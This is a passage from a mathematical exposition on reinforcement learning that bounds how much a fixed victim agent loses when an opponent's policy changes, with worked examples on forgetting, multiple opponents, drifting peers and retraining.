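The bound on the victim's loss now has one fewer factor of the horizon than it does for the per-step attacker. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the victim loses at most 1 point, whereas the per-step attacker could take 50.25. In version A, an attacker that always picks the harmful action reaches this limit. It ruins each game it plays at the first step, so the victim loses all 100 points in one game out of a hundred, or exactly 1 point on average.

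Both attackers control 1 per cent of the opponent's steps. The whole-game attacker wastes nearly all of its steps on games it has already ruined, while the per-step attacker spreads its steps over many games and needs only one to ruin each. A designer who knows that an attacker controls 1 per cent of a partner's actions can infer little about the possible harm without also knowing how those actions are grouped.

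The whole-game attacker's actions are linked across steps, so after one hostile action, the next is certain to be hostile too. No fixed set of action probabilities for each state can reproduce this, so the policy change ε doesn't describe this attacker. The bound for whole games therefore needs its own proof, which only requires taking an average.

The per-step attacker can do more harm in the worst case, but the whole-game attacker is more dangerous in some games. Suppose the victim is harmed only if the opponent plays a hostile action three times in a row. A per-step attacker with a budget of 0.01 has a one-in-a-million chance of doing this over any given three steps, so it succeeds in about one of every 10,000 games that last 100 steps. A whole-game attacker with the same budget succeeds in one of every 100 games.

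### What the victim had to lose

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the loss and all the bounds by ten, so the loss is meaningful only as a share of the value. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* writes the simulation lemma in terms of V_max, the largest possible value, which it sets to the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. In many games the victim can never collect that much. If its total return from any state lies between 0 and some smaller V_max, each deviation can reduce the return by at most V_max, and the linear bound becomes ε V_max/(1 − γ).

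If rewards are at least 0, a victim can't lose more than its value under the benign opponent, so a bound of 50.25 is vacuous for a victim whose value was 20. The guarantee is better against a partial-control attacker, because mixing with budget β preserves at least a fraction 1 − β of the benign probability of each action. Any particular sequence of t + 1 actions therefore keeps at least (1 − β)^(t+1) of its benign probability, and the victim keeps at least the same fraction of its expected reward at step t. If the expected reward under the benign opponent was the same at every step, a victim with a value of 20 loses at most 50.25 per cent of it, or about 10 points, at β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

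A total variation limit gives no such proportional guarantee, because it lets the opponent stop taking a rare action entirely. If the victim's only reward is 1, received whenever the benign opponent takes an action that it chooses with probability 0.01 at each step, the victim's value at γ = 0.99 is 1. A change of ε = 0.01 can reduce that value to 0.

### Games that are won or lost

Many contests have no reward until the end, when the victim has either won or lost. Let the game last T steps and let the total return, without discounting, lie between 0 and 1. Two coupled runs that stay identical throughout have the same result, and they do so with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. If they separate, the results differ by at most 1. Therefore

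loss ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

In a game that is only won or lost, this bound limits how far the victim's probability of winning can fall. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 9.6 percentage points in a game of 10 steps, 63.4 in a game of 100 and 99.3 in a game of 500. The loss reaches this limit if the victim wins unless the opponent plays a certain harmful action, and the benign opponent never plays it. The bound stays below 10 points in a 100-step game only if the opponent changes no more than about one action in 950. By contrast, an attacker that takes over whole games with probability 0.01 can reduce the victim's chance of winning by at most 1 point, whatever the game's length.

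*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related bound for software agents that write machine-learning programs and try to predict how well each program will score without running it. The paper treats a run as a chain of H stages that ends in a score between 0 and 1. If a model predicts every stage with a total variation error of at most ε, its estimate of the expected score is off by at most min(1, Hε), plus any error in evaluating the final stage. For a hundred stages and ε = 0.01, the first term is 1 and gives no information. The coupling argument also applies to such a chain and would reduce that term to 0.634.

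It makes a difference whether the victim keeps what it earns along the way. Lobel and Parr also give a version of their bound for games of fixed length with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. For a changed opponent and T steps it becomes

loss ≤ T − (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)^T]/ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the victim can lose at most 37.2 points out of 100. If a harmful action comes at step 90 of such a game, the victim loses only the last few rewards. In a game that is won or lost, the same action can make the victim lose the whole game, so the worst-case loss is higher, at 63.4 per cent of what is at stake. The figure of 37.2 is also lower than the 50.25 of the discounted game with the same effective horizon, because a discounted game that has lasted 90 steps is still expected to last another 100 steps.

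### Limits on the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Pinsker's inequality converts a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which learning algorithms often use instead, into one on total variation. With natural logarithms,

D(s) ≤ √(KL(s)/2),

where KL(s) is the divergence between the two sets of action probabilities in state s, taken in either order. If it is at most κ in every state, then ε is at most √(κ/2), and all the bounds above apply with that number in place of ε. Proposition 3.1, for instance, becomes √(2κ)/(1 − γ)².

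Because of the square root, a small limit on the divergence gives a much looser limit on ε. A limit of κ = 0.01 guarantees only that ε is at most 0.071, and the sharp bound at γ = 0.99 is then 88 points out of 100. To guarantee that ε is at most 0.01, κ can be at most 0.0002.

The conversion's accuracy depends on the benign policy. If an opponent moves from 50/50 to 51/49, the divergence is almost exactly 0.0002, and Pinsker's inequality gives the true change of 0.01. In version A at ε = 0.01, even the smaller of the two divergences is about 0.01, so the inequality overstates the change sevenfold and the bound rises from 50 points to 88.

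Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, use a bound of this kind to study attackers in training. Their attacker learns alongside an imitator, a policy that copies the victim so that the attacker can predict its next move. Because the attacker's policy keeps changing, they need to know how far the victim's expected reward moves with it. Their answer is

change in value ≤ γ V_max √(2 ln 2)/(1 − γ) × maxₛ √KL(s),

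where V_max is the largest absolute value that the victim has in any state. The constant √(2 ln 2) is correct if the divergence is in bits; with natural logarithms it is √2. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a divergence of 0.0002 in natural units, the bound is 198, against 200 from Proposition 3.1. It is slightly smaller because their rewards depend only on the state, so the opponent's action has no immediate effect on them. It contains the same avoidable factor of 2.

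Bui and colleagues then swap the roles. This time the victim's policy varies during training and the attacker's return is at stake. If the victim stays within a divergence κ of the policy that the attacker is meant to face, the best return available to the attacker changes by at most

γ √(2 ln 2) Δ √κ/(1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the largest absolute difference between the two players' rewards in any state. The bound has the same form as before because the mathematics takes no account of which agent is hostile. An attacker that relies on a fixed victim is exposed to changes in the victim's policy in the same way as the victim is exposed to changes in the attacker's.

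Bui and colleagues illustrate the danger with rock-paper-scissors. An attacker trained against a victim that always plays rock learns to play paper, then loses every round once the victim switches to scissors. Their theorem does not cover this loss, because it compares the best the attacker could do against each victim. The best reply to scissors also wins every round, but the attacker loses because it keeps playing paper.

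## When is the loss far below the worst case?

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the worst-case formula gives a loss of 50.25 out of the victim's 100 points. The loss in version A of the two-state game is exactly that large. In version B, where a failure lasts two steps on average, the loss is only 2.90. Both versions have the same γ, ε and benign value, so a bound that distinguishes them must use some other fact about the game. The useful one is how much the victim loses when the opponent misbehaves once.

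### One changed step at a time

Suppose the opponent follows the changed policy μ′ for the first t steps and μ after that. At t = 0 this is the benign opponent, and as t grows it becomes the changed one. Raising t by one changes the opponent's policy at only one step, so the total loss is the sum of the losses from these one-step changes.

To put a price on one alteration, let Q(s, b) be the victim's expected return from state s if the opponent plays b now and μ afterwards, while the victim plays π throughout. On average, one changed step in state s then costs the victim

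g(s) = Σ_b [μ(b | s) − μ′(b | s)] Q(s, b).

The alteration at step t comes after t steps of changed play, so the state at that point has the distribution it has in the changed game. Discounting by γ^t and adding up gives

V(π, μ) − V(π, μ′) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d′(s) g(s),

where d′ is the state-visitation distribution under the changed opponent. This is the performance difference lemma, and it is an equality.

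Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma for a single agent that changes its own policy. Their proof adds and subtracts the old value at every step, which leaves the same sum. They multiply all values by 1 − γ, so their formulas need rescaling to be compared with the ones here. The lemma also holds for a changed opponent because a fixed victim is part of the opponent's environment, and the proof doesn't require the reward to belong to the agent whose policy changes. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* list separate versions of the lemma for different policies in one decision process and for one policy in different decision processes. A changed opponent fits either description, depending on whether the victim or the opponent is treated as part of the environment.

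### The cost of one deviation

A changed policy moves a share D(s) of the probability in state s from some actions to others. The most harmful move is from the action with the highest Q(s, b) to the action with the lowest, so g(s) is at most D(s) times the gap between them. Let C, the cost of one deviation, be the largest such gap over all states. Then

loss ≤ ε C/(1 − γ).

In version B, C comes from the working state. The victim's value there is 100 under the benign opponent. In the failed state the victim earns nothing and waits for a repair, which comes with probability 0.5 at each step, so its value v satisfies

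v = 0.99 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 v), which gives v = 98.02.

A harmful action in the working state earns 0 and leads to the failed state, so its return is 0.99 × 98.02 = 97.04. One deviation therefore lowers the return by 2.96, of which 1 is the lost reward and 1.96 comes from the discounted wait. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 2.96 × 100 = 2.96. The true loss is 2.90, because the changed opponent does no harm in the failed state, which takes up 1.92 per cent of the discounted time.

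Version A has no repairs, so one deviation loses the victim all 100 points and the bound is 100, twice the true loss. Returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so C never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). When C equals 1/(1 − γ), the bound is the best linear bound from the previous section. The worst-case formula also holds in every game, so the smaller of the two bounds is always a valid guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound based on C is smaller whenever C is below 50.25.

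A longer horizon hardly increases the loss in version B. At γ = 0.999 the damage from one deviation is still only 3.00, so an opponent with ε = 0.01 can reduce the victim's value by at most 3 per cent. In version A, the same opponent would reduce it by 91 per cent. The bound based on C replaces the worst-case bound's second factor of the horizon with the damage a deviation actually does.

Watching the game is not enough to measure C. Schulman and colleagues describe a sampling method called vine that would work. It returns a simulator to chosen states, tries several actions from each and plays on for a while, using the same random numbers in each branch to reduce noise. They vary the learning agent's own actions, but a tester could vary the opponent's instead. The method works only if the simulator can return to a given state, and sampling can miss the state with the largest gap.

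### Whose visits count?

Both ε and C are maxima over states, and the lemma allows something finer. If the policy change varies from state to state, then

loss ≤ C/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d′(s) D(s),

where the sum is the average policy change over the states that the changed game visits. In version A that game spends 50.25 per cent of its time in the working state. If the opponent behaves as before once the game has failed, the average change is 0.005025 and the bound is 50.25, the exact loss.

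The drawback is that d′ is unknown until the changed opponent has played. Swapping the order of the alterations puts the benign visits d in its place. Let the opponent be benign for the first t steps and changed from then on. The same argument now gives

V(π, μ) − V(π, μ′) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) Σ_b [μ(b | s) − μ′(b | s)] Q′(s, b),

where Q′(s, b) is the victim's return if the opponent plays b now and follows μ′ afterwards. The visits are now those of the benign game, but the returns are those of the changed one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* derives the single-agent form of this equality and notes that it is of little practical use to a learning algorithm, because each candidate policy would need its own value function.

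The second version does show that an average over benign visits is enough for the linear bound. Returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) whoever the opponent is, so

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ)² × Σₛ d(s) D(s).

The benign visits and the benign loss from one deviation are the two quantities available before an attack, but combining them is not safe.

Version C of the game shows what goes wrong. It adds an exposed state between the working and failed states. A harmful action in the working state moves the game to the exposed state. From there, another harmful action causes permanent failure, while a benign action returns the game to the working state. The victim earns 1 per step in the working and exposed states and 0 after a failure. As before, the benign opponent never plays the harmful action.

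Suppose the changed opponent plays the harmful action in one out of every hundred steps in the working state, and in every step in the exposed state. At γ = 0.99 the victim loses 49.25 points. The benign game never visits the exposed state, so the average policy change over its visits is only 0.01. A single harmful action in the working state causes no loss if the opponent is benign afterwards, because the next step repairs the damage. An estimate that uses the benign game's visits and assumes benign play after each harmful action therefore gives a loss of exactly 0.

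The changed game spends only 0.5 per cent of its discounted time in the exposed state, but one deviation there reduces the victim's return by 99 points, so the lemma gives a loss of 100 × 0.004975 × 99 = 49.25. Even in the changed game, how often play reaches a state is a poor guide to how much a deviation there matters.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* has a bound that uses benign visits throughout and still holds in such games, because it adds a penalty. In the present notation,

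loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) g(s) + 2γG/(1 − γ)² × Σₛ d(s) D(s),

where G is the largest absolute value of g over all states, visited or not. In version C, G is 99 and the right-hand side is 19,602. The bound is valid but vacuous, and it is valid only because G includes the exposed state.

*Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) uses a penalty that depends on the policy change only through its average over the old policy's state visits. The penalty is proportional to the square of that average, with a single factor of γ/(1 − γ). This result assumes that the starting distribution gives every state at least some minimum probability. Version C violates this assumption because it always starts in the working state.

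A tester could bring the game closer to meeting this condition by changing where it starts. Kakade and Langford propose starting the process from a more even spread of states than usual, so that data also come from states the current policy rarely reaches. In their example of a 50-state chain, an agent acting at random would need about 10^15 steps to reach the goal. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the benefit of a change in policy is zero.

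Their analysis divides each state's visits after the opponent's change by its visits under benign play, and takes the largest ratio among states where g is not 0. If the opponent's changes never help the victim in any state, the loss is at most this ratio times the loss predicted from benign visits and benign costs. In version C the ratio is infinite. But if one test game in ten starts in the exposed state, benign play spends 0.1 per cent of its discounted time there. The predicted loss for the test games is then 9.9 points and the ratio is 4.97, so the bound is 49.25, which equals the true loss from the ordinary start. To use the bound, the tester would still need to know the ratio or an upper limit on it.

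### A first-order estimate

For small changes, the combination that fails in version C is nonetheless a good estimate. It is

estimated loss = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) g(s).

As a partial-control attacker's budget β shrinks towards zero, the true loss and the estimate both shrink in proportion to β, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion to β². Kakade and Langford use the estimate to decide how far an agent can safely move towards a new policy. Schulman and colleagues build their algorithm on the estimate because an agent can compute it from data collected under its old policy.

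Schulman and colleagues explain the square using coupled runs, like those used above for state visits. The estimate accounts for the first disagreement between the two policies but ignores later ones. It can therefore be wrong only if the policies disagree at least twice in the same run, and when ε is small the chance of that is roughly proportional to ε².

In version A the estimate equals the best linear bound, and it also counts deviations after the game has failed. At γ = 0.99 this makes it 10 per cent too high when ε is 0.001 and about twice the true loss when ε is 0.01. In version B the game has nearly always recovered before the next deviation, so at ε = 0.01 the estimate of 2.96 is only 2 per cent too high.

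The table compares the three versions at γ = 0.99. The opponent plays the harmful action with probability 0.01, except in the exposed state in the last row, where it always plays that action.

| Game | Cost of one deviation C | Bound εC/(1 − γ) | First-order estimate | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.25 |
| Version B | 2.96 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Version C | 99 | 99 | 0 | 0.96 |
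| Version C, certain attack when exposed | 99 | 9,900 | 0 | 49.25 |

The estimate is too high in version A, where a second deviation is harmless, and too low in version C, where the second deviation causes all of the loss. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to add a bound on the error to the estimate.

For an attacker that mixes a harmful policy σ into the benign one with budget β, Kakade and Langford have such a limit:

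error ≤ 2γβ²H/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γβ)],

where H is the largest absolute cost, over states, of a single step under σ. The denominator is the one in the worst-case formula, thirteen years before Schulman and colleagues' paper and more than twenty before Lobel and Parr's. In version A, H is 100 and the limit is 99.5, twice the true error of 49.75. The factor of 2 covers opponents that help the victim in some states and hurt it in others. For an opponent that never helps, half of it is enough, which is exact in version A.

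The theorem that Schulman and colleagues state for general policy changes is looser:

error ≤ 4γε²A/(1 − γ)²,

where A is the largest absolute difference between the return from a single action and the value of the state. This comes to 396 in version A. Their appendix reaches 199 one line earlier and then drops γε from the denominator to get a simpler formula.

Numbers this large are impractical for training. Schulman and colleagues report that the penalty their theory recommends would lead to very small steps, so their algorithm limits the size of the policy change instead. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* later derived a guarantee for this practical version. If the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the states the old policy visits is at most δ, performance falls by at most √(2δ) γG/(1 − γ)². The experiments in *Constrained Policy Optimization*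 used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which makes this bound about 5,600 times G. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value can't exceed 200, so the bound would be informative only if G were below about 0.036. In practice, such updates usually improve performance.

The estimate and its error limit remain standard tools. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) states the result in total variation, arguing that this is the distance that arises naturally from the performance difference. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) apply the limit to training language models. In all these cases, the agent picks a change to its own policy that scores well under the estimate. An attacker instead picks a change to harm the victim, and may look specifically for changes whose harm the estimate does not capture.

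### When the opponent has little influence

A deviation can do the victim little harm because the opponent's action barely affects the next state. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) measures this effect with the transition sensitivity δ_P, which is the largest value of the earlier influence I across all players, all states and all actions of the other players.

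Etesami proves that switching between two of a player's own actions changes its expected cost by at most 1 + γδ_P/(1 − γ). (The paper works with costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards.) The same reasoning limits what an opponent's action can do to the victim. The immediate reward changes by at most 1. At most a share δ_P of the next-state probability then moves, and each unit that moves can change the later return by at most 1/(1 − γ), discounted by one step. So

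C ≤ 1 + γδ_P/(1 − γ), and loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ_P ε/(1 − γ)².

When δ_P is 0, the bound has only one factor of the horizon, so an opponent with ε = 0.01 can reduce the victim's return by at most 1 point at γ = 0.99. In the earlier example, the opponent's action can raise the chance of a failure only from 2 to 5 per cent. If no action in the game changes the transition probabilities by more than 0.03, then C is at most 3.97 at the same γ, and so is the loss at ε = 0.01, even if failures are permanent.

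In Etesami's application, several players learn at once, and each sees the states, its own actions and its own costs. The aim is to approach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its policy alone. Over T rounds, the average distance from equilibrium shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) if the players hold their policies fixed while they collect data, and as T^(−2/15) if they update at every step. Some error remains however long they play, and part of it depends on δ_P. Earlier guarantees for such games typically contain a ratio of state visits like Kakade and Langford's, which can become enormous in games with many states, but Etesami's do not.

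The paper applies the method to job owners who choose among shared machines whose condition changes at random. If the players' choices have little effect on the machines, the remaining error is small, and it goes to zero as that effect does.

Transition sensitivity doesn't explain why version B is safe. In the working state, the opponent's action fully determines whether the machine fails, so δ_P is 1 and the limit on C is 100, as in version A.

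### Games that forget

Version B is safe because its failures don't last. To measure how quickly the effect of the starting state fades, let c be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions from any two states under the benign policies. Each step then multiplies the distance between any two state distributions by at most c. In version B, the working state always stays working and the failed state returns to working half the time, so c is 0.5. In version A, the two states never lead to the same next state, so c is 1.

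The exact identity for the change in state visits has a twin with the roles of the two opponents swapped:

d′ − d = γ (I − γM)⁻¹ (M′ − M) d′.

The proof of the linear bound lets the inverse multiply an error by the full horizon. But the entries of (M′ − M) d′ add up to zero, and M shrinks such a vector by a factor of c at every step. The terms of the series therefore add up to at most 1/(1 − γc), and

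total variation distance between d′ and d ≤ γε/(1 − γc).

For version B with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the new bound is 0.0099/0.505 = 0.0196, and the true distance is 0.0192. The worst-case bound, in total variation, is 0.4975. As γ approaches 1, the new bound approaches ε/(1 − c), which is 0.02 here, while the worst-case bound approaches 1.

A designer can compute c without knowing the attack, because c describes the benign game. The original identity also holds with the c of the changed game. In version B, this c is 0.49 and gives the exact distance. In version A, it is 0.99, or 1 − ε, because the changed opponent eventually leads to failure from both starting states. The formula then becomes γε/(1 − γ + γε), which is the worst-case bound.

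Forgetting also limits the cost of one deviation. The victim's values in any two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γc), because the difference between the expected rewards shrinks by a factor of c at every step. Replacing 1/(1 − γ) with this number in the argument based on Etesami's parameter gives

C ≤ 1 + γδ_P/(1 − γc).

In version B this equals 1 + 0.99/0.505 = 2.96, the exact cost.

In most realistic games, the effect of the starting state doesn't fade in one step. Two distant positions in a maze have no next position in common, so c is 1 even if everyone's location is unpredictable an hour later. Looking several steps ahead can give a tighter bound. If ten steps of benign play halve the difference between any two state distributions, then at γ = 0.99 the inverse multiplies an error by at most 17.5 instead of 100. An opponent with ε = 0.01 then moves at most 17.3 per cent of the discounted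 time to other states. In Garrido-Merchán's alternating game, the effect of the starting state never fades, because play from the two starting states stays out of phase. The opponent still can't change how often each state is visited, because its actions don't affect the transitions.

Fast forgetting makes it possible to drop the discount factor and measure the victim's average reward per step over an unlimited time. *ACPO* (2023) develops the theory for a single agent that changes its policy, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the results. The difference in average reward again depends on the states the new policy visits in the long run. The formula for this difference assumes that under every policy the process settles into one set of recurring states, wherever it starts. To bound the change in long-run visits, both works assume ergodicity, which in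 its usual sense also requires the process to keep returning to every state without a fixed rhythm. Version B does not meet this stricter condition because the benign game never returns to the failed state, but the argument with c needs only c < 1.

In version B, the loss from one deviation approaches 3 as γ approaches 1, so the victim's average reward falls by at most 3ε per step. At ε = 0.01, it falls from 1 to 0.971. In version A, the average reward falls from 1 to 0 for any ε above zero, because a permanent failure is certain to happen eventually.

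## What if several agents change, or the victim adapts?

The bounds so far assume that only one opponent changes its policy and that the victim's policy stays fixed. But a driver at a busy junction faces many opponents at once, and a trading program may retrain every night on what the others did the day before.

### Many opponents count as one

The victim can treat n opponents as a single opponent whose action is the list of everyone's actions. Every earlier bound then holds with ε as the change in the joint action probabilities. Suppose that opponent i changes by at most εᵢ and that the opponents randomize independently. Pair each opponent's benign action with its changed one so that the two agree with probability at least 1 − εᵢ. The probability that all the pairs agree at once is at least the product of these numbers, so

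joint change ≤ 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

Erez and colleagues prove the additive version in L1 distance. The product gives the exact joint change when the benign opponents never play the actions that the changed ones add. For example, if ten such opponents each change one action in a thousand, the joint change is 0.00996. At γ = 0.99, one of them can make the victim lose at most 9.1 points out of 100, and all ten together can make it lose 50.1.

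The joint change is much smaller when the opponents already randomize. If a hundred opponents each move from 50/50 to 51/49, the product bound on the joint change is 0.634, but the actual change is about 0.08. On average, only one more opponent plays the first action at each step, and the number who play it already has a standard deviation of about five.

None of this holds if the opponents coordinate. Suppose two partners each go left or right with probability 0.5, independently, and the victim earns 1 when they go different ways. If the partners start to copy each other, each still goes left or right with probability 0.5, so a designer who monitors them separately would measure ε₁ = ε₂ = 0. But the joint change is 0.5, and the victim's mean reward falls from 0.5 to 0.

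The effect of Liu and colleagues' partial-control attacker is easier to bound. If the attacker takes over opponent i with probability βᵢ at each step, then all the opponents are benign at that step with probability at least 1 − (β₁ + … + βₙ), however it coordinates the opponents it controls.

For games with a fixed number of steps H, Erez and colleagues bound how far the agents' policy changes can move any agent's action values, which are the expected totals that follow each of its actions. For H of at least 2, the bound is 2H² times the sum of all the agents' L1 changes. The constants in Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, imply the same factor. With H = 100 and two opponents that each change by 0.001 in total variation, this bound is 80 points out of 100, whereas the coupling bound for games of fixed length is 9.5. The looseness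 matters little in proofs about learning, where the main question is usually how the error grows with the number of games.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

One might hope to test the opponents one at a time and add up the losses. For small enough changes this works. Call the difference between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses the interaction. It is at most

4ε₁ε₂/(1 − γ)³

for two opponents, so halving both changes cuts the limit on the interaction to a quarter.

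The argument uses four coupled runs of the game, in which neither opponent has changed, only the first has, only the second has, or both have. If the second opponent's changed actions never differ from its benign ones, the run with both changes matches the run with only the first change, and the run with only the second change matches the benign run, so the interaction is zero. The same is true with the opponents swapped, so an interaction requires both to deviate in the same game. The bound follows from counting the ways this can happen. After one opponent deviates, the other's change can shift the value by at most ε/(1 − γ)² in each of two branches of the game, and the first deviation can occur over 1/(1 − γ) discounted steps.

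Because the limit on the interaction grows with the third power of the horizon, it is reassuring only for very small changes. At γ = 0.99 and changes of 0.0001, each opponent alone can make the victim lose about 1 point, and the interaction can add at most 0.04. At changes of 0.001 the limit on the interaction is 4 points, and at 0.01 it is 400.

When two opponents change, the victim can lose less or more than the sum of the losses from each change alone. If either opponent can cause a permanent failure, as in version A, the victim loses 9.1 points when one changes by 0.001 but only 16.7 when both do, because the game can't fail twice. The combined loss is larger in a safety system with two keys. Suppose the game fails permanently only if both opponents play the harmful action at the same step, and neither plays it when benign. If one starts to play it in a tenth of its steps, the victim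 loses nothing, so testing the opponents one at a time would find no loss. If both do, they play it together in one step out of a hundred, and the victim loses 50.25 points.

### An environment that drifts

When the other agents are learning, their policies change after every episode, so the victim faces a slightly different environment each time. Erez and colleagues study this over T episodes of H steps. They measure the drift by the path length, which adds up how far every agent's policy moves from each episode to the next.

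Path length matters because a learner's regret is a sum over states of its shortfall in each state, weighted by how often the policy it is compared with would have visited that state. When the other agents' policies are fixed, the weights are fixed too, and the problem splits into an ordinary learning problem in each state. Changes in those policies also change the weights, which the learner doesn't know. The earlier H² bound on changes in state visits limits the total change in the weights to H² times the other agents' path length.

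Erez and colleagues then give every agent an algorithm that keeps its own path short. The sum of its squared policy changes grows only logarithmically with T, so the changes themselves add up to roughly √T. The algorithm also keeps each action's probability above a floor proportional to T^(−1/4). The drift term in the regret is the path length divided by this floor, or about T^(3/4), and the floor adds about as much regret by forcing some suboptimal play. Balancing these two terms gives the exponent in their guarantee. For agents that can't affect one another's transitions, the rate is logarithmic because the weights never change and only the squared policy changes count.

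If each agent sees only the losses on its own path through the game instead of exact action values, the T^(3/4) rate worsens to T^(8/9). Even this rate requires every state to have some minimum chance of being visited under any combination of policies. Yorulmaz and colleagues, citing a 2025 revision of the work, say its sublinear guarantee covers only agents that affect one another's losses but not one another's transitions. The 2022 version claims T^(3/4) for general transitions, so that rate may not hold in the general case.

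Yorulmaz and colleagues address the drift directly by having agents learn slowly at the early steps of a game and faster at the later ones, because a policy change at step 3 alters which situations arise at step 8 but not the reverse. Over T episodes of an H-step game, the average regret then shrinks as T^(−3/(3H+1)), even when the comparison includes policies that use the full history of the game. It shrinks much more slowly in longer games. Halving the regret bound takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when H is 1, and about 1,300 times as many when H is 10.

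Some of that computation is probably unavoidable. With a fixed discount factor, distant rewards soon become negligible, so the algorithm can cut the game short, and its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in the required accuracy. Yorulmaz and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of computing equilibria, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem at every such accuracy. The result applies even to a central planner with a complete description of the game.

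Etesami restricts the players' interests instead. In the games covered by those guarantees, a single function tracks each player's gain from changing its own policy, up to an error α, so players who improve their own results are all, roughly, increasing the same function.

Path length can also overstate the possible harm. An opponent that alternates between two policies 0.001 apart has a path length that grows in proportion to T, so the drift bound becomes useless. But this opponent is never more than 0.001 from its starting policy, so the bounds for a single change still apply to every episode.

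### A victim that can retrain

Suppose the opponent changes once and the victim may choose a new policy. Let B be any valid bound on a fixed victim's loss, and let V*(μ) be the best value any victim policy can achieve against opponent policy μ. Three statements about this case are easy to confuse, and one of them is false.

The victim's best achievable value changes by at most B when the opponent changes. The policy that was best against the benign opponent loses at most B, and the best policy against the changed opponent does at least as well, so the best achievable value falls by at most B. The same argument with the opponents swapped shows that it rises by at most B.

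A small change in the opponent's policy can completely change the victim's best policy. Suppose that in one round of matching pennies, the victim earns 1 if its coin matches the opponent's and 0 otherwise. If the opponent plays heads with probability 0.51, the victim's best policy is always heads. If the opponent plays heads with probability 0.49, the best policy is always tails. A change of 0.02 in the opponent's probability of heads therefore changes the victim's best probability of heads by 1. The best achievable value is 0.51 in both cases.

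It is true that a victim trained for the benign opponent falls short of the best response to the changed one by at most 2B. Let π be best against μ and π′ best against μ′. Since π does at least as well as π′ against μ,

V*(μ′) − V(π, μ′) ≤ [V(π′, μ′) − V(π′, μ)] + [V(π, μ) − V(π, μ′)] ≤ 2B.

The first bracket is what the new policy gains from the change in the opponent, and the second is what the old one loses. In the coin example, the victim that keeps playing heads wins 0.49 of the time, a shortfall of 0.02, which is half the bound. But the factor of 2 is needed. If the opponent starts at 50/50, always playing heads is as good as any other policy. When the opponent moves to 40/60, that victim wins 0.4 of the time and could have won 0.6, so the shortfall is 0.2, twice the 0.1 by which the opponent moved.

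2B is also the most a victim can gain by noticing the change and retraining. At γ = 0.99, this is 18.2 points when ε = 0.001 and 100.5 points when ε = 0.01. The second figure is more than the whole value of the game.

The victim's best policy remains the best after any change within the limit if its value against the benign opponent exceeds that of every alternative by more than 2B. Large games rarely have such a margin, because two policies that differ only in a state the game almost never reaches have almost the same value.

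### What a changed peer can teach

A small change in an opponent's policy can make the victim's best response jump, which gives an attacker a reason to interfere during training. In matching pennies, an opponent that usually plays 50/50 could play heads 51% of the time while the victim is learning. A victim that learns the best response will play heads every time, raising its probability of heads by 0.5 to gain only 0.01 in its chance of winning. The attacker then switches to tails and wins every round, whereas a victim that had kept to 50/50 would still have won half of them.

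The damage in this example comes from the large second change. If the victim learns a best response to a peer that has moved by ε₁, and then meets a peer within ε₂ of that one, its value is at most B(ε₁) + B(ε₂) below the best it could get with the benign peer, where B(ε) is the bound for a change of ε. If it meets the benign peer again, its value is at most 2B(ε₁) below that best. Corrupted training of this kind has limited effects as long as the later peer stays close to the one in training and the victim finds a best response.

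Learners don't always find one. Erez and colleagues construct an environment that defeats follow-the-regularized-leader, a standard method that chooses a policy by its total record over all past episodes. In their example the environment's transitions change, but a peer that controlled those transitions could make the same changes. Each episode leads either to a safe exit or to a fork with two doors, one of which gives the learner a loss of 1. For the first third of the episodes, the peer always sends the learner to the safe exit, and door A is the one that would give the loss. The learner never reaches the fork, but it receives exact action values for every state, so it builds up a preference for door B. After that, the peer always sends the learner to the fork and moves the loss to door B.

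Door A's bad record takes another third of the episodes to wear off. Until then, the learner chooses door B at least half the time. Over 9,000 episodes it loses at least 1,500, while always choosing door A would have lost nothing. Erez and colleagues note that the switch can also be gradual. Spread over √T episodes, about 95 here, it changes the environment by around 1 per cent per episode. The attack exploits the influence of old episodes, which their own algorithm reduces.

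### Equal values, different incentives

A victim's incentive to deviate is the difference between the highest value it could achieve against its opponent and the value it achieves with its current policy. Two opponents can give a victim the same current value but very different incentives to deviate.

With γ = 0.99, a victim that receives a reward of 0.5 per step while it stays at home has a value of 50. It could instead spend one step without reward moving to an annex, where the opponent decides whether it receives 0 or 1 at every later step. The benign opponent would always choose 0, so the victim has no reason to move. A changed opponent would always choose 1, which would make moving worth 99. If the victim stays at home, the game never leaves that state and the victim's value is 50 with either opponent, but with the changed opponent it misses out on an additional 49.

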